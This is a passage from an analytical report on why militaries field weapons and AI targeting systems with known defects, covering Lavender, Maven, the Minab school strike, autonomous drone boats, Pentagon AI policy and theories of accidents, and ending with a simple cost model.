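The failure had appeared in tests, the second grade of knowledge, and the officers say the army deliberately accepted it. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one told Abraham. Officers also described constant pressure for more targets. The head of Israel's signals intelligence unit had argued in a 2021 book that people were a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

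At its peak, Lavender listed about 37,000 people. If the sampled error rate held for the whole list, roughly 3,700 of them were listed wrongly. The number of deaths can't be estimated from this figure, because nobody has published how many listed people the army attacked and the figure excludes bystanders. The officers said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, often in strikes on family homes, so a strike on a wrongly listed person could kill many people without killing any fighter.

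The real error rate may have been higher than 10 percent. The officers said the size of the list depended on where the army set the cutoff, and that it sometimes lowered the cutoff when targets ran short. People with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so a rate measured at one cutoff does not hold at a looser one. The figures below are invented to show the effect:

| Names on the list | Share wrong among the names just added | Wrong names in total | Share of the whole list that is wrong |
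|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 15% | 2,000 | 10% |
| 37,000 | 35% | 7,950 | 21% |

An army that took its sample when the list had 20,000 names would have measured 10 percent, and that figure would have been wrong by half once the list grew to 37,000. The published accounts do not give the cutoff the staff were using when they took their sample.

A large intelligence service could have checked the names more carefully. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, a team of 100 would have needed a little over nine working weeks. The longer check would have slowed the bombing, and some militants would have moved in the meantime.

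The Israeli military disputes the central claims. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position is that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions.

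Both sides may be describing the same system, since a rule can require independent verification while officers in a hurry spend only 20 seconds on it. The denial that any AI was involved is harder to accept, because the Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from the features of known ones. The evidence for the error rate and the brief checks is testimony from anonymous officers, not a published document. The account is credible because it comes from six people with firsthand experience, but the 10 percent error rate is still only a reported figure, and outsiders cannot check how the staff defined a mistake.

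### Maven and the school in Minab

The closest American counterpart is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. It detects and labels objects in images and video, and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unlike Lavender, it began mostly as a way to find things such as vehicles and buildings.

Some of Maven's error rates have been public for years. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. One officer said he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it. The accuracy figures are a poor guide to the software of 2026, but the gain in speed helps explain why commanders wanted a tool that was less accurate than their own soldiers.

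By 2026 Maven also worked with Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. President Trump blamed Iran. By March 11, the U.S. military had opened a formal investigation, and a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official cited in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

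The investigators' findings reached US Central Command in April, KEYT reported, but an official said the command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Much of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials.

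| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Preliminary military assessment, described by officials to several news organizations | Strong |
| The target information was out of date | The same assessment and other officials | Strong |
| Staff ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence | Three sources who spoke to CNN | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Maven recommended the site as a target | Bloomberg | Unconfirmed |
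| Overreliance on AI contributed | Officials involved in the unreleased review, cited by Bloomberg | Unconfirmed |
| A person made the final decision | Retired General David Petraeus, who called it his belief | Likely, but an opinion |

The best-supported explanation is an intelligence error on the target list, which The Washington Post (2026) reported as the probable cause of the strike. The military believed the site was an Iranian naval base. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, which may be why nobody had updated the entry. This explanation does not require any fault in the AI, because a program that ranks targets from an outdated entry will repeat the error however well it reads images.

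People in the military already knew that old imagery was a danger. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on it was common. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards," because an image is supposed to be only the start of a targeter's work. CNN's sources said, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, that the software used to develop targets displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that staff skipped them for "expediency."

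If that is right, Minab belongs in the highest grade of knowledge, because the failure was understood and a fix was available, which was to look at a recent picture of the site. It would resemble Dhahran, where a reboot of about a minute would have corrected the Patriot's clock, except that at Minab the warning had reached the people who could act on it.

AI may still have contributed to the strike by speeding up targeting, which leaves less time for someone to notice that a base has become a school. Bloomberg's sources blamed staffing cuts and old imagery as well as the software. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter sharply critical of the administration, summarizes their complaint as reliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. Its title overstates this, since the officials named AI as one of several causes.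 Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This may help, because image software should be good at comparing old pictures with new ones. It would help less if the checking software used the same outdated records as the software it was checking, much as the second Patriot radar in 2003 seemed to confirm a track that it may have helped create.

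### Replicator and the drone boats

Maven and Lavender leave the firing to people, but the Pentagon has also been trying to buy weapons that need less human control. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. Hicks wanted to counter China's advantage in ships and missiles in the western Pacific with machines that commanders would be willing to lose.

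The Pentagon fell short of its goal of fielding thousands of the systems. By August 2025 it reportedly had hundreds, and it moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare.

Trials of autonomous boats in the same period went badly. Reuters reported that in a Navy test off California in 2025, one boat stalled, and another ran into it, vaulted over its deck and fell back into the water. Weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support craft, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The connection between components had also been the weak point when the Navy first linked Mode 5 to Aegis.

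The Wall Street Journal described another exercise that year, in which more than a dozen boats running software from the defense company Anduril stopped in the water. Sailors warned afterward that the problems could lead to deaths. The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using one of Anduril's attack drones in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

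Anduril has a point about the trials, since engineers learn little from tests that never produce a failure, and the Navy found these problems before a battle. None of this yet amounts to fielding a weapon despite a known failure mode. The risk comes from producing the boats while still testing them, and the maker of one of the boats in the collision was already building dozens a month. The Ukrainian soldiers had no stake in Anduril's drone and could see for themselves whether it hit anything.

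### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

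The directive's senior review requirement has two large exceptions. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks do not need the review. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx all fit that description, so the directive exempts the kind of weapon with the worst documented record. This exemption made sense to its drafters because these systems were old and familiar, and seconds matter in using them. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

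Targeting software falls largely outside the directive because a person approves each strike. Defense Tech Insights (2024) noted that no single public Pentagon policy set out how troops may use an algorithm's output to choose targets. A rule that distinguishes selecting targets from recommending them would treat a system like Lavender as only recommending them, even if the officer approving a recommendation spent 20 seconds on it and checked only the target's sex.

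### The January 2026 strategy and GAO's survey

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, in three coordinated memos. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy as a wartime-speed agenda. The main memo (Department of War, 2026) orders the military to become "AI-first" and calls for giving users the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive internal requirements that slow projects, including some on testing.

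Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth telling commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," meaning systems that do not behave fully as people intend.

Earlier officials had usually denied that a defect was serious or promised to fix it later. Hegseth accepted the risk of error in advance for a whole class of systems and set no limit on how much error was acceptable.

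The Department of Defense, however, had older rules that restricted its use of AI. A 2021 memo set six "Responsible AI" tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. *Responsible AI*, a public web page, states that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it aligns with the department's ethical principles.

From June to August 2025, GAO surveyed officials from ten military components about one AI project each to see how closely they followed the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The projects included automatic target recognition. GAO published the results on October 14, 2026. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, and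 three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

The answers about monitoring matter most for this kind of software, because an error rate measured in a trial can change when the enemy, the weather or the cutoff changes, and only continued checks will detect the change.

GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the 378 the department had reported by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The tenets are also nonbinding guidance. But other evidence in the review supports the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts that the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that the division responsible for the work had filled three of its ten posts. An Air Force respondent added that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their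 data and algorithms. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to charter the council and address staffing, but had carried out neither by October 22.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

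Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the most capable AI models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that supplying them would endanger soldiers and civilians. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

Pentagon officials answered that they had no interest in using AI for weapons without human involvement, and that the law and department policies already governed the matter. They also objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out, arguing that a commander in a crisis cannot depend on a supplier's permission. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and on October 13 it asked the full federal appeals court in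 Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were mostly arguing about different questions, reliability and authority. On reliability, a developer's warning about its own product deserves weight because the developer has seen more of its failures than anyone else and loses business by admitting them. But Anthropic also had a reputation for caution to protect, and it did not publish an error rate for Claude in a weapon. On authority, the Pentagon's position is stronger. Elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight, and rules that vary by company are a poor substitute for law. This argument supports the Pentagon changing suppliers more clearly than it supports punishing Anthropic.

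The exception Anthropic wanted would not have kept Claude out of the targeting work in Iran, because people still approved the strikes. Like Directive 3000.09, the exception distinguished machines that fire weapons from those used to advise people.

### The cost of waiting

Hegseth's case for speed rests on the real danger that soldiers may die before a better system arrives. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Software that guides the drone over the last stretch can keep it on course. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A Ukrainian commander who waited until that software was nearly perfect would lose soldiers and ground.

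Civilians could also benefit from targeting software. People misidentify targets too, and the Minab strike relied on an outdated entry that people had probably failed to update. Software that reliably flagged buildings whose use had changed might have saved the school.

But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors, because faster software also allows more strikes. The officer who could approve 30 targets an hour by hand could approve 80 with Maven. If 5 percent of the targets approved by hand were wrong, that would be 1.5 mistakes an hour, and the error rate with Maven would have to fall to about 1.9 percent to keep the number of mistakes from rising. More strikes may also end a war sooner, which could save more people than the extra mistakes kill, but planners have often wrongly expected bombing to shorten wars.

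The argument is strongest for a drone aimed at a tank on a front line, where few civilians remain and the alternative is a drone that misses. It is much weaker for a list of fixed sites drawn up years before a war. A building in Minab could not move away while the attackers checked a recent image of it, and the check would have taken very little time.

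## The pressures behind the decisions to field

Checking a recent image of the school in Minab would have taken very little time, and restarting the Patriot computer at Dhahran took about a minute. Repairing the SLQ-32 took the Navy more than 4,200 modifications and over $300 million. People left both easy and difficult problems unfixed, so the difficulty of a repair cannot be the main reason they did so.

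The table compares ten cases in which someone had probably recorded the defect beforehand. It leaves out Jarrett, Yugiri, Flight 752 and the F-15Es lost over Kuwait because there is no public evidence that anyone had already recorded a defect in the weapons involved. Most cases involved several pressures, and the one listed for each is a judgment about which mattered most.

| Case | Defect | Grade of knowledge | Who knew | Measure instead of a fix | Main pressure | Harm |
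|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No sign on the displays that a track was climbing or descending | Predicted by analysis, if one engineer's memory is right | An RCA engineer and his boss | None; operators compared readings | Schedule: design settled before users could change it | 290 killed; the display's share is uncertain |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Clock error | Understood with a fix in hand | The Patriot Project Office | A warning with no time limit | Organizational: engineers misjudged how crews used the weapon | 28 killed, 98 wounded |
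| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Overbroad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Seen in tests | Army testers | Reliance on crews whose training omitted the problem | Organizational: the finding never reached the training | 2 killed |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | False missile tracks | Reported by users | Units in Jordan and Kuwait; Raytheon staff | Launchers on standby, after the Tornado | Operational: fear of missile attack | 1 killed |
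| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unreliable IFF | Seen in tests of earlier software; reported by users | DOT&E; the ship's sailors | None on public record | Operational: combat with few ships to spare | One jet lost, two minor injuries |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Weak part in the gun's drive | Reported by users | The manufacturer, according to South Africa | None | Organizational: no warning to other owners | 9 killed, 15 wounded |
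| Sergeant York, 1985 | Poor detection and reliability | Seen in tests | The Army, the Pentagon, GAO | A warranty, then cancellation | Schedule: production before testing | No combat use; $1.445 billion spent |
| SLQ-32, from 1977 | Serious flaws, details classified | Seen in tests | The Navy's testers | A monthly production limit | Schedule: money the Navy would otherwise lose time in spending | No proven deaths; costly modifications |
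| Lavender, from 2023 | About 10 percent of selections wrong, by officers' accounts | Seen in tests | Israeli intelligence staff | A check of about 20 seconds | Operational: demand for targets | Unknown |
| Minab, 2026 | Outdated target entry | Understood with a fix in hand, if CNN's sources are right | Targeting staff | Alerts that staff could skip | Operational: speed | 157 killed, by the UN's count |

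Schedule was the main pressure in both cases where the main recorded harm was financial. This pattern may partly come from differences in the records. GAO examined these purchases for years, while a failure to pass on a warning, like the one between Jordan and Kuwait, usually comes to light only after someone dies.

### Schedule pressure

In *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation*, GAO (1979) reviewed how the services had tested six weapons with a combined estimated cost of $12 billion. In five of the six programs, officials had cut or skipped planned tests of features that could decide a battle, without clearly assessing the risk. The Army reduced the number of test missiles from 115 to 80 for Patriot, from 159 to 90 for the shoulder-fired Stinger, and from 146 to 60 for Roland, another air defense missile.

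Army testers told GAO that lack of time was probably their greatest problem. When development ran late, the services rarely postponed deployment, so the time for testing shrank. A program that sets aside 12 months for testing has only three left if development runs nine months late, so the weapons that are hardest to develop can get the least testing.

Early in the Patriot program, the Army replaced planned arctic and tropical trials with limited laboratory work to save money and avoid a one-year delay. Its own test agency objected. The Army also dropped extensive flight tests and moved the decision on full-scale production from April 1983 to April 1980. GAO warned that important technical and operational questions would remain open. The cuts are good evidence of pressure on the program, but they may not explain the later deaths, because the tests GAO listed would not obviously have exposed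 the clock error or the false tracks.

Concurrency can still be a sensible choice. The Air Force began producing the MK-12A, which carries a nuclear warhead back through the atmosphere, before its flight tests had started. The Pentagon told GAO that pausing for six months to finish testing would cost about $30 million, and that the remaining tests mostly repeated earlier ones. If a fault discovered later would cost $300 million to repair, waiting saves money only when the chance of such a fault is above 10 percent:

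chance of a fault × $300 million > $30 million

This leaves out any harm from the fault itself and any danger from fielding the weapon late. GAO complained that the Air Force had never formally assessed the risks or the benefits. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, had observed in 1972 that starting production early had caused "real waste of both time and money in almost every program" that tried it.

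Once production starts, money already spent begins to affect the argument over whether to continue. Economists advise ignoring such sunk costs because no later decision can recover them. In Hawley's story, the Army fielded an oversensitive Patriot control panel because it had already paid for it, which sounds like a failure to follow that advice. The Army officers who defended the Sergeant York in 1985 had a better argument. They compared the cost of finishing 263 guns with the cost of stopping, and early production had made finishing look cheap. Concurrency thus gives officials honest reasons to continue as well as bad ones. The Navy had already bought most of the SLQ-32s it wanted by the time it authorized full production.

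Some deadlines had little to do with the enemy. The Navy wanted to start producing the HARM anti-radiation missile in fiscal 1980, but a House committee refused the money. According to GAO, the committee blamed the request on "adherence to an artificial" service date. Congress itself set the fielding date that forced the Air Force to develop and produce the B-1B bomber at the same time. Auditors still found, in testimony summarized in GAO's *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (1989), that urgency and the cost of prototypes outweighed the need to find and correct shortfalls.

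Late testing also wastes the knowledge it produces. In trials of the EF-111A, an Air Force jamming aircraft, flight crews reported many problems with the controls and displays. The Air Force started the next round of trials before the first results were available. Testers spent much of that round rediscovering design flaws that engineers should already have corrected.

### Organizational pressure

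Officials' reluctance to learn how a weapon performed had causes other than lack of time. In its 1979 letter, GAO credited part of the explanation to a 1972 report by the Commission on Government Procurement. The commission found that testing is expensive and slow, and that a weapon's advocates believe a bad result at any stage can endanger the program or delay it needlessly. It thought that perhaps only a strong testing organization that insisted on doing its job could overcome this reluctance.

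Congress meant DOT&E to be such an office, but formal independence did not ensure accurate reporting. In 1988, GAO examined DOT&E's reports to Congress on six weapons and found incomplete or inaccurate statements in every one. The errors consistently made the weapon or its testing look better than it was. Careless mistakes should sometimes make a weapon look worse, so this pattern suggests bias. In testimony that September, GAO added that the Pentagon had often changed approved test plans in ways that favored the weapon, and that contractors' employees and consultants were monitoring tests on site. These six programs date from the office's understaffed early years and cannot be taken to represent its later work, which included blunt warnings about Mode 5.

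The services had more to lose from a failed test than DOT&E did. A 1992 Newsweek investigation, cited in *Machine Failing*, reported that the Navy could not risk failure in the Aegis sea trials because it feared Congress would stop paying for the program. The Navy's data sheet for Congress on the Aegis cruisers, the class that included Vincennes, left out the testers' finding that the computer program needed improvement. The Air Force described some launches of its new cruise missile as partial successes even though the missiles crashed.

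Warnings also became less useful as they were passed along. According to GAO's *The Army Needs More Comprehensive Evaluations* (1984), Army evaluators mostly recited test results and seldom addressed what would happen if the Army fielded a weapon before solving its technical problems. In 1991, the Patriot office similarly warned crews about long running times without saying how long was too long. A commander who is told only that a problem exists has to work out how much it matters, usually with less information than the engineers have.

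Blaming the crew after an accident can help keep a design in use. In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing*, the ship's touch-screen controls, in backup mode, let sailors at different stations take over the steering and confused them about who controlled each propeller. Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid accidental rudder changes. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held no one accountable for the software, and it hired the original contractor, Northrop Grumman, to help with the redesign.

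### Operational pressure

Commanders in combat usually have to take a weapon as it is, defects included, and decide whether going without it would be worse. Silkworm missiles in 1988, Scuds in 1991 and Houthi attacks in 2024 were all real threats. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Such threats make a defective weapon worth keeping, but they also make its crew quicker to believe a false alarm.

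Hurried deployments made this worse by removing chances to find problems. Vincennes had skipped exercises, Gettysburg had spent little time sailing with its strike group, and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment. Each of these gaps was tolerable if everything else worked. Vice Admiral Wikoff, who accepted part of the blame for the Gettysburg shootdown, wrote that accurately assessing the accumulated risk would have prompted more questions and better backup.

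Many of these emergencies had causes that had built up slowly. The Navy was short of cruisers after years of trying to retire them, and the Army had let its Patriot crews lose skill at tracking aircraft. Operational pressure explains why a commander accepted the risk that night, but often a schedule or budget decision had already removed the safer option.

The pressure continued after the Gettysburg shootdown. Three months later, in March 2025, DOT&E issued an early fielding report on a newer version of Aegis, Baseline 9.2.3, while that software family was still in operational testing. DOT&E rated the version "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability problems.

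### Four theories of why it happens

Researchers have proposed four general explanations that bear on these cases. The table gives the evidence each would lead an investigator to expect.

| Theory | Why accidents happen | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw, too fast for people to intervene | New kinds of failure, even in well-run units |
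| High-reliability organizations | Units lack the experience, wariness or freedom to catch errors | Less harm from the same defect in better units |
| Normalization of deviance | People accept a warning sign a little more each time nothing goes wrong | Limits that loosened step by step |
| Software development lifecycle | Developers hear from users too late to change the design | Predictable faults that date from the design stage |

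The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory of normal accidents in 1984. He argued that some systems need two incompatible kinds of management. Trouble spreads through them quickly, so people need central orders to follow at once, but their parts also interact in complicated ways, so the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening. He therefore called accidents in these systems "normal," meaning inevitable in the long run.

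The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. Interference probably created a false track, a second radar seemed to confirm it, and an order to prepare became an order to fire. Perrow's emphasis on interaction also explains why backup systems protect less than they seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship can identify a jet by IFF, data link or voice, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if a single cause, such as a heavy battle, disables all three one time in 50, the crew loses them together about 20 times as often. Gettysburg had trouble with all three on the same night.

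Perrow's theory does not explain Dhahran, where engineers had already understood the fault and written the correction. It also does not fit the Tornado case if testers had already seen Patriot confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. These cases cannot refute the theory in general, however, because they include only failures that someone had recorded in advance and exclude accidents that surprised everyone, which the theory explains best.

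High-reliability theory began with organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as nuclear submarines and air traffic control. Hawley draws on the version by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who say such groups are constantly alert to small errors. Of the four theories, only this one readily explains why the same defect harmed some units and not others. In 2003, one Patriot crew held fire on a false missile track, though it had more time than the crews that fired. Gettysburg is the only Navy ship in the Red Sea fighting known to have shot down a friendly plane.

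The theory does much less to explain how crews came to have such difficult equipment. It also cannot account for Dhahran, where nothing on the screen could have alerted the crew. On the McCain, a habit the theory often praises did harm. The captain found some automated functions hard to understand and got used to running the system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. Much of the supporting research also comes from peacetime operations, where safety competes with fewer other goals. Aircraft carrier flight decks are a favorite example, yet the Gettysburg accident happened within a carrier's own strike group. Hawley adds that the groups the theory describes often have to build a separate culture that puts them at odds with the larger organization, which few Army units could do.

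The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle lost in 1986. Before the accident, NASA's engineers repeatedly found that hot gas was damaging the seals in the shuttle's rockets. Each time a shuttle came back safely, they treated that amount of damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, they were following the rules, but their idea of acceptable risk had shifted.

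Patriot's automatic mode followed the same path, from a ban to an exception for Scuds to routine use by 2003. The absence of a shootdown in 1991 was weaker evidence than it seemed. Patriots engaged about 44 Scuds in that war. Even if each engagement had carried a 6.6 percent chance of hitting a friendly plane, a run of 44 without one would happen about one time in 20:

0.934⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05

Normalization could also explain the response to Gettysburg's intermittent IFF faults, since sailors had weeks to get used to them. But normalization takes time, and the strike on Dhahran came only two weeks after the Israeli data on the Patriot. The Israeli army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the Gaza war, knowing the measured error rate. The Navy told the Pentagon that the SLQ-32 was effective and withheld its problems, which suggests that officials knew the results would look unacceptable.

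The best account of how defects get into weapons is the software lifecycle theory, which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, proposed in *Machine Failing*. The McCain collision supports the theory more clearly than the Vincennes shootdown does, because the Navy modernized the McCain's controls without consulting its own human factors specialists. When the Navy surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

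Ding also studied a success, the US Air Force's use of flight-scheduling software during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The software came from Kessel Run, the Air Force's in-house development group, which worked with users in short cycles. When the number of flights overloaded the program, engineers repaired it within 12 hours with help from its users. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single mission, and scheduling software does not have to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles.

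Waterfall development was so common in the Pentagon that it cannot explain why one Patriot battery fired and another did not. To show how much it raises the risk of accidents, a study would also have to include weapons that were developed this way and had no accidents. Waterfall development explains little about Lohatla, where a mechanical part broke, or Minab, where the best-supported cause is an old entry on a target list.

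The four theories mostly explain different stages of the same process. Late feedback lets a defect into the weapon, uneventful use makes it seem harmless, and a weak crew or an unlucky combination of events lets it kill someone. All four are least helpful where officials knew the failure rate and decided to tolerate the harm it would cause, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender.

### Why inquiries favor operator error

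Military inquiries seldom trace this process back to its beginning. Officers with operational backgrounds usually staff the boards, and according to Ding, who interviewed a specialist in military accidents, they want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page Fogarty report and none to RCA, the prime contractor for Aegis. The count is a crude measure, and Fogarty did recommend changes to the displays, but he did not ask who had designed them that way or why.

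There are also practical reasons to concentrate on the crew. The last minutes before a launch leave recordings and living witnesses, while a design meeting 15 years earlier may leave neither. General Electric had bought RCA, the main Aegis contractor, by the time Vincennes fired. A commander can discipline a captain within weeks, but redesigning a display takes years and money from another budget. A finding of operator error may also be correct, though incomplete, since someone on Vincennes did misreport the altitude.

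An inquiry with a wider scope can reach a different conclusion. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory began the Patriot Vigilance Project to study how alert Patriot operators were. The researchers traced 20 years of the weapon's development, then warned against blaming the operators too much and pointed to faulty ideas at the start of the design.

Hindsight distorts how people assign blame to designers as well as crews. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An investigator who knows that an airliner was climbing will find it hard to imagine how uncertain its altitude seemed to the crew tracking it. Hawley objected on these grounds when an Army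 board said the tactical director should have aborted the missiles that killed Lieutenant White.

Jaffe's request for an altitude indicator on Aegis was an ordinary engineering dispute in the 1970s, with good arguments on both sides, though it seems prophetic after Vincennes. A footnote in *Machine Failing* gives RCA's side, and Jaffe himself conceded that his managers had some valid objections. The screens had little room, more data might overload the operators, and the width of the radar beam could make the rate of climb unreliable. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

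In hindsight, GAO's 1979 letter is also easy to mistake for a prediction of the Patriot failure at Dhahran twelve years later. GAO warned that Patriot was heading into production with doubts about its effectiveness against "the revised threat estimate." But the letter did not mention the clock, long running times or Scuds, and an official who had followed all its advice might still have fielded Patriot with the same error.

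A fairer test is whether a warning identified the fault, what would trigger it and the likely result, in terms its recipient could have acted on at the time. The Israeli data of February 1991 comes close to meeting this test because it showed the Patriot engineers which part of the system was drifting and how fast.

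## When fielding a weapon with a known defect is justified

The Army had no reason to take Patriot out of service in February 1991, even though the Israeli data was a very clear warning of the defect. Scuds were falling on Saudi Arabia and Israel. A battery that lost its aim after 20 hours had some chance of stopping one before then, and withdrawing it would have removed that chance. Testers and users find faults in every complex weapon, so withdrawing every weapon with a recorded defect would soon leave the military with no complex weapons.

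### The cost of withholding a weapon

Deaths caused by delaying a weapon are hard to see. Investigators collect recordings and question witnesses when a weapon kills the wrong people, but when soldiers die because the weapon that would have protected them is still in testing, people blame the enemy and nobody investigates the test schedule. An official who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too cautious, which works against the pressures to field early.

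After reviewing the 2003 war, the Defense Science Board knew Patriot's faults well but still wanted the Army to keep and upgrade the weapon. Its planned replacement, MEADS, was not due to take over fully until about 2015. Until then, the board expected Patriot to remain the main American defense against aircraft and missiles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, makes a similar argument for its cars. It cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that modeled deploying cars that crash slightly less often than human drivers and compared this with waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, deploying early prevented more harm. That result depends on the early cars already being safer than what they replace, so it does not support fielding a weapon whose defect kills more people than the weapon saves.

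### A simple model

Let *b* be the harm a weapon prevents each month and *d* the harm its defect causes. An operating restriction, such as an order to check by radio before firing, gives up a share *r* of the benefit and removes a share *s* of the defect's harm. The choices are then worth:

- withholding the weapon: 0
- unrestricted use: *b* − *d*
- restricted use: (1 − *r*)*b* − (1 − *s*)*d*

Restricted use beats unrestricted use when *sd* is greater than *rb*, meaning that the restriction prevents more harm than it lets through.

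Suppose that a weapon prevents 10 deaths a month and its defect causes 3, and that restricting its use reduces the deaths prevented by 10 percent and the deaths caused by 80 percent. Withholding the weapon saves nobody, unrestricted use saves a net 7 people a month, and restricted use saves a net 8.4. The other rows change one value at a time.

| Situation | *b* | *d* | *r* | *s* | Withheld | Unrestricted | Restricted |
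|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 7 | **8.4** |
| Heavy attack | 50 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | **47** | 44.4 |
| Few attacks | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −2 | **0.3** |
| Almost no attacks | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | **0** | −2.5 | −0.15 |
| Clumsy restriction | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | **7** | 4.4 |

The best choice depends on the threat as well as the defect. With these values, commanders should keep the restriction until the weapon would prevent 24 deaths a month, then lift it. If attacks almost stop, they should withdraw the weapon.

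Counting withholding as zero assumes that nothing else does the weapon's job. If an older weapon does part of that job, *b* should count only the improvement. The Army still had the Vulcan gun when Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York, so it gave up only whatever improvement the new gun offered over the Vulcan.

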